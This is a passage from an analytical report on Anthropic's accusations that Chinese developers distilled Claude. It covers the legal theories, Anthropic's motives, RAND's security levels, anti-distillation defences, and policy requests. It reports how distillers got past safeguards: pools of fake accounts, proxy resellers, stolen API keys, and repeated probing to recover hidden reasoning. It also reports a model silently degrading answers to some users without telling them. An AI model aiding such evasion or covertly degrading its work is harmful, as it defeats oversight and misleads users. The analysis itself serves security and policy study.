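Anthropic's best reply is that distillation makes developers' choices about safeguards matter sooner. Anthropic says distillation lets a developer copy abilities with a fraction of the time, computing power and money needed to develop them independently. A careless developer with a weak model does little harm, but distillation can give that developer a strong one. It may also let companies that could never have paid for the research build a dangerous model, so more developers would have to decide about safeguards.

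A delay before attackers get a dangerous model gives defenders time to prepare. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, its selected partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. GLM-5.3 came out in August. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, and it treats that interval as the time defenders have to prepare. If the lag were six months without distillation and four with it (both numbers are invented), defenders would lose a third of their head start every time American developers produced a more dangerous model.

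This reply is sound, but it makes Anthropic's security case depend on how much distillation speeds up Chinese developers, which the company has said it can't precisely quantify. If Zhipu would have taken only a week or two longer without distillation, the effect on security is small. Even if the reply is right, stopping distillation would only delay models like GLM-5.3, so defenders would still have to fix the flaws that such models can find.

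## Is distillation theft, and does Anthropic's own interest weaken its case?

American officials often describe distillation as theft. In his April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors of trying to "steal American AI", as Ticong (2026) reports in *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'*. In its February announcement, Anthropic made the narrower complaint that the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

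The campaigns that Anthropic describes combine several acts, and different laws apply to each. The table sets out the main ones under American law.

| Act | Law that might apply | What a claimant would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on Claude's answers | Copyright; trade secrets | That it owns a protected work which the developer copied, or a secret which the developer took by improper means | AI-written text usually has no copyright owner, and any customer can get ordinary answers |
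| Breaking the terms of service | Contract | A binding agreement with the developer, a breach, and a loss that followed | The developer may have bought its access from a reseller |
| Opening accounts with false identities or stolen cards | Fraud; computer misuse, if Anthropic had already banned the user | Deliberate deception for gain, and who was behind it | Resellers usually open the accounts |
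| Using stolen API keys | Computer misuse | Access without authorisation and, in a civil suit, at least $5,000 of loss | Linking the keys to the developer |

American courts have barely addressed the subject, which Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, calls "largely uncharted". The day after Anthropic's February announcement, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company had not announced any lawsuits. In August, Variant's *License to Distill*, the most detailed legal analysis, still treated a suit by Anthropic as hypothetical. Variant is a venture capital firm that sees distillation as a useful check on the largest AI companies, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also presents the arguments against its position.

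### Training on the answers

Copyright is probably Anthropic's weakest claim. A distiller copies only the text that Claude writes, and American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally does not make someone the author of the result. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the Office also rejected the argument that the law had to change because foreign companies were distilling American models. Anthropic's terms give the user any rights in Claude's answers. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) also finds that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law.

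Even if Anthropic held a valid copyright in Claude's answers, a distiller could argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission, especially when the copy serves a new purpose. The distiller could say that it learns patterns from the answers and does not republish them. Anthropic's best precedent is a case in which a court rejected fair use for ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. But those summaries, unlike Claude's answers, were written by people, and ROSS has appealed. Anthropic also relies on fair use when authors and music publishers sue it over its own training data, so any argument that narrowed the defence would help those plaintiffs.

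A trade secrets claim is more promising. Anthropic would have to identify information that it took reasonable steps to keep secret, and show that the developer got it by improper means. The federal statute counts misrepresentation as improper, so fake accounts might meet the second requirement. The first is harder to meet because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. An article on Mondaq describes one theory, that the secret is everything the model has learned, which its owner lets people use but never hands over. Variant says no court has accepted that answers collected in bulk can stand in for the secrets behind them.

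The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used bots to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking data on that scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. But that competitor was rebuilding an existing database piece by piece. Claude composes each answer when someone asks, so a distiller has no equivalent collection to copy.

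Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full, non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had got around its controls and recovered full reasoning traces. Of everything Anthropic alleges, this comes closest to theft in the ordinary sense. If Anthropic could prove it, it could show that the developers had defeated its protections to get text it deliberately withheld from every customer. It would still have to persuade a court that the reasoning Claude wrote in response to a developer's own question was Anthropic's secret.

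### Breaking the terms of service

Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". Customers click to accept the terms when they sign up, and American courts routinely enforce agreements made that way. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a Chinese developer bought access or transcripts from a reseller, Anthropic may have a claim against the reseller but none against the developer, unless it can show the two worked together.

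A court may also refuse to enforce a contract that works like a copyright, because only federal law can create copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to let the social network X use its terms to stop a company called Bright Data from copying public posts, partly because X did not own the posts. Anthropic similarly gives away its rights in Claude's answers but claims it can stop customers from training on them. It has better arguments than X did, since most courts allow contract claims despite this objection and Anthropic's business customers pay for the service.

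Anthropic has itself argued that copyright law can override a contract. When Reddit sued it for scraping posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic said that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims and moved the case to federal court. In March 2026 the judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, where Anthropic has raised the argument again. If Anthropic wins there, the ruling would help companies that distil Claude fight claims that they breached Anthropic's terms.

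The access terms are easier to defend because they concern conduct, not copying. They require accurate account details and forbid customers to share credentials or bypass Anthropic's protections. Since Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies, it would not need to prove what such a company did with the answers. But it would need to prove a loss, and a developer with a working payment card pays for every request. The judge in the Bright Data case dismissed the contract claim because the only specific loss X described came from copying and reselling the data, not from access to it.

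Some scholars think courts should not enforce the ban on training at all. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, say such terms discourage honest research, limit competition and create something like copyright where none should exist. They accept that AI developers would then have fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid.

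### False accounts and stolen keys

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren* that using authorised access for a forbidden purpose does not break this law. An engineer with a valid account who trains a model on Claude's answers has therefore probably broken a contract rather than committed a computer crime.

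Using an API key stolen from a legitimate business to access Claude is different, because it looks similar to the conduct in *United States v. Cuomo*, which Sokhansanj cites. In that case, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who extracted records from a public government website by entering other people's credentials.

Courts have also accepted that a user who returns through fake accounts after losing access to a service has no authorisation. Anthropic's account of Alibaba fits this pattern, since it says Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts soon after Anthropic banned the first. But Anthropic would have to show that Alibaba controlled both pools and knew it had lost access. A civil claim also requires a loss of at least $5,000, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating an intrusion counts.

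Paying with someone else's card is the clearest crime on the list. But Anthropic says the operators of proxy services typically use the stolen cards and keys, and a developer could say it knew nothing about them. This makes the most obvious crimes the hardest to attribute to the developers. The act Anthropic most clearly attributes to them is training on the answers, which is the least obviously illegal.

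A court victory might achieve little anyway. Variant calls Anthropic's claims against companies in China "a right without a remedy", because Anthropic could win judgments but rarely enforce them. Just Security says the same of criminal charges against people in China, which is one reason its author prefers sanctions.

### Why officials call it theft

Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* says that distillation is neither new nor illegal, while American officials speak of theft. Both can be right, because the newspaper means the technique and the officials mean how Chinese companies allegedly got the American models' answers. The American agencies' September advisory called distillation a legitimate and useful technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but in CyberScoop's summary, the government also accused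 the companies of distilling "illegally".

Specialists are more cautious than either. In June 2026 the New York Times asked whether the practice was illegal and answered "That's not clear", attributing this to the trade secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, says the legal stakes depend on how the developer gained access to the teacher model and what limits governed that access. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms, which suggests that doing so was not clearly a crime already.

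The choice of word matters because it affects which law people ask for. If distillation is fraud or unauthorised access, the government can go after fake accounts and the people who sell them. Calling it theft implies that Claude's answers are property, most obviously Anthropic's. Sokhansanj warns that this would give the largest AI companies a new right to control text that no person wrote, and to stop honest competitors as well as dishonest ones.

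### Anthropic's own training data

Many people responded to the February announcement by pointing out how Anthropic had trained Claude. Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk is a rival, and he acknowledged in court that his own company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, but neither fact makes his charge against Anthropic false.

The simplest charge is that Anthropic learned from other people's writing and so can't complain when others learn from Claude's. Anthropic can answer that a judge found that training on copyrighted books could be fair use. That does not answer the stronger charge, which is about how Anthropic got the books. The same judge found that fair use did not protect Anthropic's acquisition of books through piracy, according to ChannelNews' *Sony And Warner Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Music Piracy*. Authors had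 sued Anthropic, accusing it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries instead of buying them. In September 2025 Anthropic settled with them for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. If distillation is wrong because of how the developer got the text, Anthropic's own record on that point is poor. A distiller who pays at least gives Anthropic its price for each answer, whereas the authors got nothing for the pirated copies until they sued.

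Other plaintiffs make similar accusations, which remain unproven. Reddit says Anthropic bypassed the site's technical safeguards and falsely claimed to follow its rules. In August 2026 the publishing arms of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic, alleging "one of the largest and most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property in history", according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), they say Anthropic took lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries and scraped websites that had paid for licences. They also say the $1.5 billion settlement is too small to deter a company worth $2 trillion. Anthropic replied that it was the third lawsuit from the same lawyers and that training is fair use, according to The Straits Times' *Sony, Warner Music sue Anthropic over songs used in AI training* (2026).

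Just Security's article replies that the distillers deliberately used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions. This distinguishes them from a company that collects public web pages, but much less clearly from one that downloads pirated books. The article's better reply is that American courts can hold an AI company responsible for infringing copyright. Book authors sued Anthropic and received $1.5 billion, but Anthropic has little hope of collecting anything from a company in China.

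Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies does little by itself to answer the charge of hypocrisy, since authors can also refuse to let AI companies use their work. The ban differs from an author's refusal in its reason, which is that Chinese law lets the state demand a company's cooperation. Just Security's article concludes that the government's security interest does not depend on whether Anthropic behaved well. That is true, but it doesn't answer the hypocrisy charge, and the security argument is only as strong as the evidence that distillation makes dangerous models arrive sooner.

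Anthropic could consistently say that anyone may train on text they obtained honestly, whether books or Claude's answers, and object only to fraud and evasion. But its terms also forbid customers who pay under their own names from using Claude's answers to train a competing model. The hypocrisy charge is hardest to answer on that rule, though the charge has no bearing on whether Alibaba or DeepSeek did what Anthropic says they did.

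### What Anthropic gains from the accusation

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to complain about Chinese developers. Their open-weight models compete with Claude, and any company can run them without paying Anthropic. Just Security's article, which supports Anthropic, says that American labs spend billions on training and need to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees, which becomes harder if rivals extract the same abilities and give them away. Variant predicts that the American labs will lobby on national security grounds to stop American companies from using Chinese models, because copyright and contract law give them no good way to do so.

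The timing of the disclosures fits a lobbying campaign. In February 2026, a month after the Commerce Department loosened its chip rules and while Washington was still debating them, Anthropic accused the first three developers and cited their campaigns as a reason to restrict chips. In May, while President Trump was visiting China, it published a policy paper that presented distillation as a key challenge in competition with the country. The June letter about Alibaba reached senators shortly before a hearing on AI. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American response as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation". The timing shows that Anthropic wanted to influence policy, but it doesn't show that the company invented anything, since a company with a genuine complaint would also raise it when officials were paying attention.

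Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies costs it sales, which suggests that it takes the security argument seriously. Refusing to serve a rival AI developer could be good business, but the ban also covers Chinese-owned manufacturers, shops and banks that will never build a competing model, and their subsidiaries abroad. Turning them away does little to protect Claude from competition. Still, Anthropic can believe the security argument and also benefit from it.

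Administration officials who did not share Anthropic's view of chip exports still took the distillation claim seriously. The administration loosened chip controls that Anthropic supports, but Kratsios issued his memo three months later. In early 2025, a year before Anthropic named anyone, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

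The dispute over chip smuggling shows that a claim can hold up even when the people making it stand to gain. In March 2025 Amodei said that DeepSeek had smuggled some of its chips. Anthropic benefits from tighter export controls, while chip makers Nvidia and AMD lobby against them, so neither side is neutral. Prosecutors have since produced evidence that smuggling takes place. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges over AI servers allegedly diverted to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports on the indictment of Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company. Prosecutors say that a packing list showed 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips going to Kuala Lumpur, and that one of Lui's associates later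 emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

Both cases are still allegations, and Lui's alleged customer was the Chinese government, not DeepSeek. In February 2026, a senior American official said the US government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. That supports Amodei's general claim, but he was discussing an earlier model.

A motive reduces how much an accusation proves by itself. Suppose that a company would accuse its rivals 90% of the time if they were distilling its model, and 30% of the time if they were not, because the accusation is useful either way. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who began by thinking distillation as likely as not should then believe the accusation with a probability of

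$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

If an accuser with nothing to gain would make a false accusation only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives about 95%. The company's motive makes its accusation weaker evidence, but the accusation still raises the probability of guilt. It could lower that probability only if the company were more likely to accuse innocent rivals than guilty ones.

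Because doubt remains, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's honesty. People who want the government to act have also asked for such evidence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written before the September advisory, supports a bill that would require officials to identify the distillers publicly, partly because the debate had relied on disclosures by the targeted labs.

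Anthropic's interest matters most for claims that only Anthropic can check, such as its attribution of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. It matters much less for the company's policy arguments, because anyone can examine the reasoning. Whether distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, for example, doesn't depend on Anthropic's commercial interest.

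## How well can AI labs protect themselves?

AI labs defend against spies by restricting access to their files and ideas, and they make distillation harder by limiting what customers can learn from model answers. No lab has shown that it can keep out a determined intelligence service, and Anthropic does not promise to. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a large success against distillation, but outsiders cannot yet check it.

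### RAND's five security levels

The best-known framework for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords to armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The report describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which adds measures to those of the level below.

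| Level | Attackers it should stop | What such an attacker can spend | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside security firms |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee's access | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, a programme against insider threats |
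| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million, state backing | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage with no connection to the outside world |

A Chinese intelligence service could belong in either of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations a year of the size that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the largest kind. So whether SL4 would keep China's spies out of an American lab depends on how high the lab ranks among their targets.

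In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5. Disconnecting the computers that hold the weights from the internet would help, but labs make their money by selling access to their best models over the internet. RAND did not think the security products and methods then available could protect a connected system from a capable and determined state.

The levels are expert estimates, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others said no system could do much to hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought such a deep cut was neither necessary nor practical.

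Labs do not publish which level they meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI, said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, and expected the practice to decline. A lab that keeps weights on laptops falls short of SL2.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic moved from level 2 to level 3 (ASL-3) of its own scale in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers two standards, one for preventing misuse of the model and one for protecting its weights from theft.

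Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect the same month, defined which thieves the security standard should stop, including activists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The standard covered state hackers only when they used broad, untargeted techniques, not when they designed an operation specifically to break into Anthropic.

That version of the policy also narrowed the standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the revised footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The standard therefore does not cover an employee who works for China's Ministry of State Security, however clumsy. RAND's SL3 is stricter, because it should stop insiders as senior as a leading member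 of the research team. Despite the similar names, a lab that met Anthropic's standard might not meet RAND's.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, it commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research. However, it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

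Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer, so if one careful lab paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace of development. This is a better argument against pausing than against spending more on security, because strong security at Anthropic protects its weights whatever its rivals do. But it would do less to protect the rest of the world if a thief could steal an equally good model from another lab.

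Anthropic is still trying to stop state attackers. It has started research projects, which it calls "moonshots", that aim for unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by employees. Anthropic has not claimed that it can already keep such attackers out.

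According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about Anthropic's latest public risk assessment, Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but has more classifiers that block requests. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5, which is on general sale, would therefore also have Mythos 5, and could run it without any classifiers.

The blog also reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring, which checks records of past activity, did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from the same assessment. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks.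 Anthropic says that nobody took weights or breached its core networks. It contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip, much as Google found most of Ding's uploads only after learning of his conference appearance.

### Why a short secret is harder to guard than a model

One of RAND's measures for SL4, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds a model's weights, protects weights better than training methods. If the limit were one megabyte a second (an invented figure), a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to copy out, which would give the security team time to notice. A page of notes about a training method would take a few thousandths of a second, and an engineer could also just remember it.

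Labs can keep model weights in a few places, because most employees can use a model without reading the file. Training methods are harder to restrict, because engineers need to know a method to improve it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to these secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, after consulting 20 experts. They point out that one finding may exist in code, a design document, chat messages and several people's heads, and that a thief needs only one of these.

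The researchers counted 44 ways to obtain algorithmic secrets. Six have no direct counterpart in RAND's work on weights, including getting information out of former employees, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They ranked human spying as the greatest threat.

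Labs may also be creating a new way for secrets to leak by using AI coding assistants. An assistant that can read the whole codebase might show one team's secret to an employee on another team who isn't allowed to see it.

The main defence is to divide information so that few people know a complete set of secrets. At lower security levels, this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, which puts little burden on staff. The measures against state operations are much more restrictive. They include travel restrictions, a duty to report relationships, bans on working from unapproved places, compulsory holidays that give colleagues a chance to notice anything odd, and false information planted to trace leaks. At the highest level, staff could not work remotely on the protected secrets, and some might live on site.

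A lab that adopted these rules would slow its own research and probably lose staff to competitors with fewer rules. The travel and relationship rules would be hardest on researchers with family abroad, including the Chinese-born researchers who already face most of the suspicion.

Many secrets may not be worth the effort of protecting them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some discoveries give an advantage for only weeks, because other researchers find them independently or something better replaces them. But a good training method, once stolen, can improve every model the thief later trains, so in some respects it is worth more than the weights of a single model.

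Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard focuses on protecting model weights. The controls the company planned in 2024 included restricting access to training techniques, so it does guard some of its algorithmic secrets. But it has set no comparable public standard for preventing the theft of secrets a few lines long, which Amodei described in 2025.

### How Anthropic tries to stop distillation

Distillers look like customers, so labs cannot simply shut them out as they would try to do with spies. RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model, and at SL3 it recommends limiting the number of requests from any one set of credentials. Such a limit does little against an operator with 25,000 accounts, so Anthropic combines several defences.

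Classifiers and related systems scan for the repetitive traffic that distillation produces. When Anthropic's systems flag a request to Fable 5 as possible distillation, they send it to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. The distiller loses Fable 5's answers but still gets something useful, since Anthropic says Zhipu went to some trouble to collect reasoning traces from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also tries to link accounts that belong to one organisation so that it can ban them all at once. Even then, the collection may soon resume, as Anthropic found when Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic therefore shares technical signs of each operation with other companies and the authorities so that they can recognise the same operator elsewhere.

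Identity checks make it harder to open new accounts. In February, Anthropic said it was strengthening them for educational and research accounts. The checks work less well against an operator with convincing false documents, and not at all against stolen API keys, because the key's owner has already passed them. In its September report, Anthropic describes an intruder who used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks.

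Other safeguards limit even accepted customers. Anthropic usually shows them only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and it restricts changes to the record of a conversation. A program that uses Claude sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, and could alter it. The API rejects a request if someone has changed the reasoning in Claude's latest turn, which removes one way of steering the model.

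### What the October figures show

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic had also made it harder to use proxy networks to probe Claude repeatedly for its protected reasoning, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The change addresses a weakness that Anthropic reported in September, after one developer tried more than 12,000 requests and reused the few that worked.

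Reuters does not report how Anthropic measured the reduction, which periods it compared, or how many tokens distillers still get. The method matters because Anthropic can directly count only the extraction it recognises. If it uses the same system to block distillers and to count the requests that get through, the count will leave out any distillation request the system fails to recognise.

Suppose that Anthropic used to miss a share $s$ of all extraction, that it still misses the same amount, and that it has cut the rest by a factor of $k$. The true reduction is then

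$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

If Anthropic missed a tenth of the extraction and cut the rest a hundredfold, the total fell only about ninefold. Even blocking all the extraction it detected would have cut the total only tenfold. If it missed three tenths and cut the rest a hundredfold, the total fell a little over threefold. The reduction would be smaller still if some distillers had switched from methods that Anthropic recognises to ones it doesn't.

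Anthropic has some reason to worry about missed extraction. Its count of Alibaba's exchanges jumped between June and September, possibly because it overlooked some traffic at first. But a safeguard that applies to every request, such as better protection of hidden reasoning, would also hinder distillers Anthropic has not identified, so the true reduction in extraction could be close to the announced one. Outside testers could help check this by trying to extract reasoning before and after such a change, since their results would not depend on what Anthropic's systems detect.

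Even a real hundredfold reduction might leave distillers with enough to be useful. If most of Alibaba's estimated 755 billion tokens were reasoning, a hundredth of them would still be more text than DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The first examples of a skill help a student model most, so cutting the quantity by 90% removes much less than 90% of the benefit. The safeguards would hurt distillers most by stopping them from collecting examples of new skills when a new Claude model comes out.

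The announcement covers extracted reasoning, and a distiller can still train on Claude's ordinary answers, including its code.

Anthropic also says that the new system is "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". The comparison is more plausible for hidden reasoning than for distillation in general. Requests for help with a weapon have a recognisable subject, and attempts to extract hidden reasoning may have a recognisable aim, but a distiller's request for ordinary code looks like anyone else's. Even a robust filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's headline about 133 million contractor chats refers to conversations in which the bioweapon filters were off. Protection against distillation likewise depends on whether the new safeguards also apply on the cloud platforms through which other companies sell Claude.

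### Tests by outside researchers

Academic tests of individual defences have been less encouraging. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang applied nine versions of three defences to a teacher model's 10,000 answers, then trained student models on the results. The first defence had another model reword the answers, lightly or heavily. The second replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong answers. The third shortened the answers, either by removing the worked steps or by cutting each answer off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

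Jiang compared each student with one trained on the original answers, using competition maths problems, short programming problems and 80 two-part questions about everyday and academic subjects. A protected student's score divided by the unprotected student's score gives a ratio, where 1 means the defence had no effect. Across nine versions and three tests, 26 of the 27 ratios were between 0.93 and 1.03.

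The exception was removing the worked steps, which more than halved the student's maths score. Heavy rewording slightly raised the maths score, from 67.8% to 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the score for open-ended questions from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but the programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, a difference of four problems out of 164 that is probably due to chance.

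These results may understate how much the defences help. Jiang's ten experiments did not test the student before training, and the study deliberately used a student that was already capable. If the student could already solve most of the problems, spoiling its training data would make little difference, and the ratios would stay near 1 whatever the defence. The open-ended questions were also graded by the same small model that the students started from, which may have missed mistakes that a better grader would have caught.

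In another respect, Jiang's test favours the defences because the simulated distiller did no filtering. A defence that fails this test should do no better against a real developer. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues reached a similarly discouraging conclusion, saying in their paper's title that distillation defences "easily break".

The one defence that worked in Jiang's test is similar to Anthropic's practice of hiding full reasoning, which supports the company's decision to concentrate on that practice. But it made no difference to programming, the skill that several of the accused developers most wanted. Jiang did not test defences that detect suspicious requests or link accounts. Anthropic's broader system of defences could therefore be much better than any measure in the study, but the evidence for that comes from Anthropic.

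### What honest users pay

Some defences harm customers. A company that gave wrong answers to 30% of requests would lose its customers long before it stopped any distillers. Hiding Claude's reasoning does less harm, but it makes Claude's mistakes harder for programmers to trace.

Classifiers also flag innocent users. Anthropic puts its false positive rate at less than 0.1%, though Reuters does not report whether that means requests, conversations or accounts. Suppose it means requests, and that Claude receives 100 million honest requests a day and 2 million from distillers (both numbers are invented). A filter that catches 95% of the distillers' requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones would flag 1.9 million requests correctly and 100,000 by mistake each day.

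Most of the flagged requests would then come from distillers. But if the safeguards cut distillers' requests to 20,000 a day, the filter would catch 19,000 of them and still flag 100,000 from honest users, who would then account for more than five out of six flagged requests. So even a filter with a low error rate can mostly affect users who have done nothing wrong, especially once the safeguards have reduced distillation.

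How a lab treats flagged requests matters as much as how often it flags them. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, AI researchers objected that the model was giving some people worse answers without telling them. Anthropic apologised within days. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) reports that the hidden safeguard applied to suspected distillation, and that Anthropic would now openly send such requests to Opus 4.8.

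*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, written by a critic, describes the dispute differently. It says that requests suspected of distillation already fell back to Opus with a notice to the user, as did requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. In this account, the silent limits applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Anthropic had stated that scope in advance, so the complaint was that it did not tell users when it applied the limits to their own requests.

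The critic's version is more specific and better explains why AI researchers in particular were angry. It also describes a different kind of protection. A filter on distillation is meant to stop a rival from training on Claude's answers, while a limit on AI development would stop a rival from using Claude as an engineer, which Alibaba allegedly did as well. But such a limit is hard to define, because AI safety researchers use many of the same methods as those who build new models. The critic expected Anthropic's filter to catch more than the company intended, since its earlier filters had often blocked harmless requests.

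Secrecy made these errors worse. A researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research might have published too low a score, with no way of knowing the safeguard had affected it. A programmer might have spent hours looking for a mistake in their own work. A visible notice lets both try another model or complain.

Anthropic's visible safeguards may be easier for a distiller to probe than hidden ones, as WinBuzzer notes, because every notice shows which requests the filter has caught. A hidden safeguard could also leave a distiller training on poor answers without knowing it. Jiang's results give little support to the idea that this would weaken the distiller's model, at least for maths and programming, where student models trained on a large share of deliberately wrong answers scored about as well as the others.

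## What has Anthropic asked of the US government, and what has it got?

Anthropic has asked the US government for help against espionage and distillation, and for tighter controls on chips. Officials took up its complaint about distillation two months after it first named Chinese developers. From July 2025 they mostly went against its advice on chips, until a scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 helped change their minds. They have taken less public action on espionage against the labs, the subject of Anthropic's longest list of requests.

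### The requests

In the part of its March 2025 submission on lab security, Anthropic asked the White House to:

1. Set up classified and unclassified channels through which labs and intelligence agencies could warn each other about threats, including foreign misuse of AI models.
2. Have labs and agencies monitor adversaries' AI capabilities together, along with the Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the US).
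3. Make adversaries' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection, to give early warning and support export controls.
4. Speed up security clearances for people in the industry, who cannot see classified warnings without them.
5. Direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write cyber and physical security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI models.
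6. Direct NIST to write standards for confidential computing, which keeps model weights and users' data encrypted even while chips are processing them.
7. Reward stronger security through government purchasing, by requiring it of systems that support federal work.
8. Have the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study what security highly agentic models might need, so that people keep control of them.

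A lab can pay for better security, but it needs the government to declassify warnings or give its staff clearance to read them. Apart from the threat-sharing channels, Anthropic's requests would do little about distillation, because clearances and encrypted weights don't stop a customer from saving Claude's answers to train another model.

In December 2025 Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider industry-wide restrictions on access to frontier models for companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern. Anthropic had adopted a similar rule three months earlier, and Chhabra said that to its knowledge no other frontier developer had done so. A Chinese-owned company that Anthropic turned away could therefore buy access from an American competitor. An industry-wide rule would prevent that, which would help national security if Chhabra is right about Chinese law,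 and would also remove a commercial disadvantage for Anthropic. It would do less to stop distillation, because distillers already hide who they are.

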